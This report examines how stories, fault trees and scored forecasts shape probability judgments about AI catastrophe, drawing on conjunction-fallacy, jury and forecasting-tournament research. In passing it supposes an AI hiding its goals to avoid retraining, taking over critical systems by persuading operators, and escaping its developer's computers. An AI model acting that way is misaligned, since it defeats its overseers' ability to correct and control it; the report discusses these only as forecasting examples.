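The list of parts can also influence the answer. *Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), describes an experiment they had published in 1978, in which college students looked at a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a version with three of the main branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

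People moved only a small part of the deleted branches' share to "all other problems", though they would have moved all of it if they had noticed what was missing. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other" in the full diagram | Correct share for "other" after deletion | Share people gave |
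|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

(The "correct" share is the one that people who saw the full diagram gave to the same causes.)

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same shortened diagram moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what had disappeared, including the whole ignition system. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

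In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to causes missing from a diagram. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). All three could apply to a published model of AI risk, whose readers have much less experience of the subject than a mechanic has of engines. The model can include a box for "other causes", but this experiment suggests that readers will assign it too little probability.

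Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account of why the wording and level of detail matter. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

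Replacing "an accident" with "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" generally increases its support, although both descriptions cover the same events. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Their experiments confirmed that the judged probability of a hypothesis rises when the hypothesis is unpacked and falls when the alternative is unpacked.

Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 9, which gives a judged probability of 10%. If listing several kinds of catastrophe increases the first figure to 1.5, the probability rises to 14%. If someone lists ways in which people might prevent a catastrophe instead, and the second figure goes up to 13.5, it falls to 7%. Listing both brings it back to 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

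Unpacking an event into the separate ways it could happen is different from dividing it into steps that must all happen. ASI-PATH, the fault tree for superintelligence, does both. It lists many ways safety measures could fail, which could make people's estimates too high. It also requires six conditions to hold together, which could make the final estimate too low if people don't properly adjust each condition's probability for the earlier ones. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Narrative arguments have a similar problem, since a writer can describe one outcome in much more detail than the other.

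### Structured aids for analysts

Intelligence agencies have taught their analysts structured methods for decades. In one such method, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of collecting support for a favourite.

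*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned this method with others from the same intake who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the other group's. Both groups showed unpacking effects. Mathematically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, then averaging them across analysts, worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%.

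This result supports using formal rules, but not asking people to divide up a problem. The corrections came after the analysts had made their judgments and required no extra insight from them. A group of reviewers could apply both corrections to their estimates of AI risk without agreeing on a model.

BARD is a program that helps groups build Bayesian networks. It guides beginners through choosing variables, drawing arrows between them and entering probabilities, then does the calculations itself. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz et al., 2020) found that lay people solved complex probability problems more accurately with BARD than with general training in probabilistic reasoning.

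The experimenters could work out the correct Bayesian answer to those problems from the information they supplied. The experiment therefore shows that the software helps people combine evidence when the problem contains the information they need. Arguments about AI catastrophe would benefit from that too, but most of the disagreement is about which arrows and numbers to use, and BARD can't supply those.

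### Language-model forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of forecasting questions quickly, so they allow larger tests. Telling them to reason in a structured way doesn't seem to improve their forecasts much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested instructions such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events or imagining different scenarios, and later researchers describe the gains from such prompts as limited.

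Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, went further and changed how the forecast is calculated. Their system, AuditForecast, first looks for a standard quantitative model that gives a starting probability. It then identifies relevant news that the model doesn't cover, gives each item a multiplier, and applies the multipliers to the odds. A starting probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Two items with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 would raise the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

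Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary system that searches the web, discusses the evidence in prose and then states a probability. They tested two OpenAI models on 831 questions and a Google model on 709. With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast reduced the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on those from another market, Kalshi. It also did better than the ordinary system with the other two models. The improvement doesn't seem to come from extra research, because AuditForecast made far fewer web searches than the ordinary system in a separate test at medium and high reasoning effort.

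This is the closest comparison so far between structured forecasts and narrative ones. But many of the questions were about share prices, and for price ranges the system nearly always used a standard statistical formula for how prices move. No such formula exists for AI catastrophe. On price questions, the starting probability alone was better than two specialised forecasting models, which suggests that a good formula contributed much of the advantage.

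A smaller test compared ways of combining the parts. With the same starting probability and news, the full system scored 0.076, against 0.082 when the language model weighed everything in prose. The score was also 0.082 when the researchers removed the check that merges items with a common cause. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they come from only 37 events.

The structure did make mistakes easier to find. After the events, Cao and colleagues used another language model to review the multipliers for share-price questions. It rated 73% as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. The wrong sizes were far more often too large than too small. The system had included 74% of the relevant factors it could have found at the time. In one period, news of a ceasefire involving Iran was driving the market, but only about half of the forecasts treated it as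 a factor, even though the search summaries often mentioned it. A reviewer could spot this omission by checking a short list of inputs.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested a looser form of decomposition on 500 questions about politics, economics and other current affairs. One language model wrote three to five smaller questions for each main question, and another researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro read these questions and answers before making its forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without them to 0.132 with them, and the forecasts that used them scored better in 94.4% of random resamples.

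The improvement came entirely from the part of the score that measures calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but the trade-off would be useful to someone who needs accurate risk levels. However, the language model was given more research in the second condition, some of it two days newer, and no rule combined its answers to the smaller questions. We can't tell whether the improvement came from dividing the question or from the extra information.

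*LEAP* (2026) describes a method better suited to separating the effect of structure from the effect of more research, because it starts from a fixed set of evidence. A language model judges how likely that evidence would be under each possible outcome, and a rule combines those judgments into a forecast. Researchers could compare this forecast with a prose forecast made from the same evidence.

A language model's direct estimate of a probability also differs from the one calculated from its answers to smaller questions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests this by asking a model for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In one task, based on an inspection log for a machine with three possible faults, the model answers seven separate questions: one about the event, three about how likely each fault is, and three about how likely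 the event is given each fault. Correcting the fault probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes at most about a quarter of the average gap between the direct and calculated estimates. A modeller who fills in a Bayesian network with simulated experts' estimates may therefore get a different risk from the one the same experts would give if asked directly.

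## Experiments on stories and probability

People who reason about AI risk in prose often judge a whole sequence of events at once. Each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole sequence happens. Suppose a company's new AI system has a 10% chance of causing billions in losses (all figures here are invented). If a quarter of such disasters would involve falsified accounts, the chance of a disaster with falsified accounts is 2.5%. If half of those would also follow a rushed safety test, the chance of the full story is 1.25%. Yet the full story is the easiest to picture, and many people would find it the most convincing.

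The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, even though P(A and B) can't exceed P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for this fallacy in more than 3,000 people. Their most famous problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

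Tversky and Kahneman think people answer the easier question of how well each description fits what they know about Linda. When the experimenters described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

### The invasion of Poland

The experiment most relevant to AI risk took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates for this comparison and two similar ones.

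| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students' estimates) | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

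The forecasters thought the invasion and the diplomatic break together were more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion, and this high figure raises the estimate for the two events together, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

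No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them broke the rule. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was further from the truth. Perhaps those who saw the short version hadn't thought of a war in Poland. If thinking of one would have raised their estimate for a break in relations to 0.6%, then 0.47% for a break following such a war would be coherent, and the mistake would be the 0.14%. The students and mechanics who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree made the same kind of error. A vivid story about an AI catastrophe could therefore mislead readers about how likely that story is, or it could correct an estimate that was too low because they had overlooked the possibility.

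Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above the possibility that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", although that motive rules out revenge and self-defence. The effect tends to appear when a motive is plausible but doesn't come to mind by itself. Arguments about misaligned AI often supply such a motive, for instance that a system would hide its goals to avoid being retrained. Readers who find this motive persuasive may forget that it also narrows the claim.

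### Changing the wording

The main objection is that the effect shrinks when the question asks about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found this themselves when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Most of the students (65%) gave a higher figure for the second question. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error.

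Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who get the Linda problem "wrong" are sensibly answering a different question. In ordinary language, "probable" can mean plausible or credible, and the experimenter has supplied a description of Linda that would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. When they asked 18 students in Munich what "probability" meant in the problem, only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. In their studies, 82% to 88% of students made the error when they ranked the statements by probability. When students instead estimated how many of 200 such women fitted each statement, none of 20 made the error in one study and 3 of 23 did in another.

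In those studies each student judged all the statements, which makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, gave the statements to separate groups of participants instead. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about the likely result, and Mellers acted as referee. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The phrase "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who is either, so some participants saw "and are", which is harder to misread.

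| Other descriptions the participants judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, which they ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect alone. It disappeared only when participants judged one clearly worded description on its own. A second character, James, produced no effect in the first experiment. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* and again found the effect for Linda but not for James.

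The objection therefore weakens the claim that people can't reason about probability, but it applies less to readers of AI scenarios. Someone who reads AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, doesn't normally see the bare claim next to it, so the experiments with separate groups are closer to that reader's situation. A unique event is also hard to express as a frequency, because there are no similar cases to count.

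In the health survey, errors also fell from 65% to 31% when students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, even though the question still used percentages. Combining this step with the frequency wording reduced errors to 11%. A formal model similarly forces people to consider the parts separately, which should make their answers more coherent.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

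Psychologists have also tested whether thinking about an outcome makes it seem more likely. John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election expected a Carter victory more than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Derek Koehler's 1991 review of these experiments concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis whenever a task makes them treat it as true for a while, because they see the problem from that point of view and interpret the evidence accordingly.

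This could affect formal models too, because someone who spends weeks drawing a fault tree for an AI catastrophe is explaining how it would happen, and may therefore come to find it more likely. Building a second model of how people avoid the catastrophe, as the Analytica modellers suggested, might offset the effect.

### Stories in the jury room

A trial is a better comparison for the AI debate than the Linda problem, because jurors have to make sense of conflicting and incomplete evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors do this by building a story. In a 1988 study, they took a real case in which one man, Johnson, had killed another, Caldwell, and turned the evidence into 119 statements. The prosecution presented the killing as murder and the defence presented it as self-defence.

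Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence in different orders. Each side's evidence followed either the order of events, as in a story, or the order in which witnesses had testified. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), 78% voted guilty when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. Jurors were also most confident when they heard the evidence as a story.

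The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the gap of 47 percentage points is a serious reason to doubt that a persuasive story reflects strong evidence. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) mentions an unpublished experiment with a similar result. When the opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, 75% of mock jurors convicted, compared with 40% when it previewed the defence's. Telling a weak story may even be worse than telling none. Conviction rates were 48% to 54% when the defence told a weak story and 42% to 45% when it told none, although this difference could have been due to chance.

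Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, explain that jurors are more confident in a story when it covers the evidence, has no gaps or contradictions, and resembles events they already know about. They conclude that jurors give too much weight to consistency and plausibility and too little to the credibility of the sources. Readers of AI scenarios may do the same. Because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, they also have to judge plausibility from other things, such as films or the history of earlier technologies.

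### The case for stories

Stories also help people notice causes. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. The judge's instructions listed the legal conditions but did not explicitly ask whether the company's actions had caused the injury. Fifteen students relied mainly on a chronological story, and 12 of the 20 raised the question of cause unprompted. Seven of those 12 tested it by imagining that the company had acted differently, for example whether an assault in a shopping centre would still have happened with more guards.

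Only one of the 20 students fully considered every legal condition on the list. The study is small, but it illustrates a trade-off that also applies to AI risk. Someone who works through a fixed set of variables is less likely to skip one, while someone who follows events in order may discover a link missing from the list.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, partly because scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. Failure can be just as probable but harder to turn into a good story, because it can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. Suppose a safety plan has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 95% chance of working if the earlier ones have. The plan succeeds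 only about 60% of the time, but a story in which every step works would sound reasonable throughout, so relying on such stories could make AI look too safe.

Writing several contrasting stories may help with overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that this can widen people's ranges for uncertain quantities, which are usually too narrow. Similarly, Hastie and Pennington expect a juror who finds two coherent stories to be less certain of either. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?*, a study of individual differences, found that jurors who built a single story and ignored the alternatives chose more extreme verdicts and were very sure of them. This doesn't prove that making them consider a second story would have helped, since people who look for alternatives may be more cautious anyway.

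Wider ranges improve calibration only up to a point. If someone's 90% ranges contain the true value half the time, the ranges should be wider, but if they always contain it, they are too wide. It is also unclear how this benefit would carry over to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2070. People answer such a question with a single probability rather than a range, and that probability could move in either direction depending on which stories they write.

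Planners can use stories without deciding how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models, recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI this way. It notes that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. This works well when preparation is cheap or useful in many futures, but when two preparations compete for the same budget, planners still have to judge which danger is more likely.

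### Experiments with stories about AI

Research on narratives about AI risk mostly measures how concerned people are and what they are willing to support. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that doomsday warnings draw attention away from present problems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained very concerned about present problems even after seeing the warnings, and they consistently prioritized dangers such as bias, misinformation and job losses over existential risk.

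Campaigners have drawn a lesson from this kind of preference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about harm to jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. They think extinction narratives have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. This may be good advice for a campaign, but a message about jobs can raise more concern than one about extinction regardless of which danger is greater.

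A public event at Harvard, where a talk was followed by a two-sided conversation, had a clearer effect on stated probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. The change was larger among people who knew less about the subject. Those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence, with a correlation of 0.29. The paper presents this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but the mock jurors who heard evidence as a story became more confident too, so effective presentation could produce the same pattern as good arguments. The audience had also chosen to attend, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of a story from the effect of the arguments around it.

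AI systems can now write a different story for each reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives under different policies. The experimenters compared using the system this way with reading a short expert text on the same topic and with using the system to write about something unrelated. The topics were cuts in science funding, with 1,007 participants, and satellite cybersecurity, with 894.

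For satellites, the personal stories shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's text, and by 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the first shift puts the average story reader above about 70% of those who read the expert's text. For science funding, the shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could have been due to chance. The stories also made the scenarios feel closer, even to people who disliked AI. Neither topic was AI risk, but the same technique could easily produce a personal story about losing control of AI, which would add vivid detail but no evidence that the event will happen.

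None of these four studies compared participants' answers with what later happened. Researchers could do so by choosing questions about AI that will have answers within a year, such as whether a company will report a particular kind of accident. One group would see only the questions, another would also read a detailed scenario, and a third would read several contrasting ones. Comparing the groups' Brier scores would show whether stories about AI make people's forecasts more accurate or merely change them.

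## Scored forecasts about AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers can score the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, such as how well AI systems will do in a mathematics competition. They can also check whether people who disagree about the long-term risk come closer to agreement after months of argument. People disagree about how much we can learn about catastrophe from either exercise.

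### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't act on such probabilities. Most risk estimates come from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers use the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, the reference classes people have proposed include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

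A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and politics, where no comparable theory exists, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

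This objection applies to formal models too, because their inputs are mostly judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any honest estimate has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which the model can't calculate. But part of their argument favours formal models. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI systems, owes the public an explanation that people can examine. Carlsmith's model gives them much more to examine than a single figure of 5% would, because it divides the estimate into six steps.

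Readers of the essay made the good point that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for both sides. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

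The other reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an action would change the risk. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their products controllable. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because an official can tell little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular decision would change that chance.

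### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record wouldn't help, because scoring rules barely punish people who exaggerate small risks. If an event has a true probability of p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is the cost of the forecaster's error. Someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event pays about 0.0001.

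Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster's score is worse by an average of 0.01³ ÷ 3, or about 0.0000003, per question. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

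Most of that trillion comes from having the two forecasters answer *different* questions, so that one of them may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. The variance of the difference is then about 0.01⁴ ÷ 3 per question, and the number needed is

1.645² × (0.01⁴ ÷ 3) ÷ (0.01³ ÷ 3)² ≈ 81,000,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. If all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 800 are enough.

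A simpler test needs only one forecaster, who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events would happen is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none did, we should suspect that the forecasts were too high. This test can detect exaggerated small risks when there are many rare events to check. Extinction doesn't provide many events, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to it, so the lack of a reference class is a much stronger objection than the scoring rule.

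The essay also suggests that scoring encourages exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so people with a wide range of estimates have a reason to choose the high end. As a footnote explains more accurately, the rule rewards people for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5% should report about 2.5%. That is far above the lower figure, but anyone weighing the cost of prevention needs the mean, as with Carlsmith's steps.

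Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting, which would raise the average estimate. They deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to prove their case, but we can't use it to judge whether the estimates are too high.

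### A tournament that changed few minds

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months, with incentives to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

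These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

Since nobody could check the long-term answers, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on some real questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works here. It assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, which requires evidence that could change their minds. In any future tournament, participants could also do well by copying the published medians.

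The organisers reported that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This would help explain the result, because an argument about one AI system won't do much to settle a disagreement about, for example, how quickly societies adapt to new technology.

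The forecasters mostly didn't use quantitative models. Their written reasons included stories in which AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The tournament therefore shows that exchanging narrative arguments didn't produce agreement, but it didn't test whether a shared formal model would have done better.

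### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
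| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 (the product of the four ratios between the columns). But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so it is probably fairer to count them as a single surprise of average size, which gives about 3 to 1.

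The experts had no such advantage in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, and this made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. These results therefore don't show that experts forecast better in general.

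Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't tell from these scores which group to trust about extinction.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple formal rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions suited such rules because they were about quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

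### Choosing questions that matter

Near-term questions are more useful if the answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. A tree of conditional forecasts can help find such questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a 10% chance that by 2030 an AI system will escape from its developer's computers. If one does escape, she gives a 60% chance that governments will respond with binding rules. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

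| What happens | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, then binding rules | 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% | 15% | 0.9% |
| Escape, no binding rules | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% | 35% | 1.4% |
| No escape | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |

The products add up to her original 5%. An escape would raise her estimate to 23% (2.3% divided by 10%), and no escape would lower it to 3%.

She can now compare this question with others. The value of a yes-or-no question is

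P(yes) × P(no) × (risk if yes − risk if no)².

If her probabilities are right, this is how much learning the answer would improve her expected Brier score on the catastrophe itself.

| Question for 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system escape from its developer's computers? | 10% | 23% | 3% | 0.0036 |
| Will the AI industry's revenue pass $1 trillion? | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.0001 |
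| Will an accident caused by AI kill a million people? | 0.5% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.0010 |

The accident would change her mind the most, but it is so unlikely that she would probably learn very little from waiting to see whether it happens. The revenue question could easily go either way, but neither answer would change her mind much. The escape question is the best of the three, but even that one would reduce her expected Brier score by less than 8%, from 0.0475 to 0.0439.

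Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.5%, with a 2% chance of an escape, a 6% risk of catastrophe if it happens and a 0.4% risk if it doesn't. After an escape, the two estimates would be 23% and 6%. The ratio between them would fall from about ten to about four, but the gap would grow from 4.5 to 17 percentage points. Without an escape, the estimates would be 3% and 0.4%, still far apart. Like the participants in the tournament, the two forecasters would mostly agree on what had happened but disagree about what it meant for the risk.

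One tournament question of this kind is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would barely help us choose between them.

### Catastrophe forecasts for 2030

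Some forecasts of catastrophe have much earlier deadlines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own answers. Catastrophes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

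If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest chance, 21.5%. Even with practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

With 18 risks at 10% or more and six others at 5% or more, the expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe by 2030 is at least 2.1. With the safety measures, it is at least 1.45. Dependence between the risks doesn't affect these averages, but it greatly affects the chance of avoiding catastrophe entirely. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as high as 78.5%.

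A quiet five years would therefore count strongly against the panel only if the risks are mostly independent. They overlap, since a biological weapon designed with the help of AI could count as both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". To score the forecasts, someone will also have to decide how much of a large financial loss was due to AI. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise expert belief and aren't calibrated frequencies. But the deadline is 2030, so researchers can at least begin to check the forecasts.

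### Scoring the Millennium Prize question

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, because skill at forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others. Narayanan also co-authored a large study of such forecasts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations who answer questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute.

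One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. A quarter gave about 81% or more, and another quarter about 30% or less.

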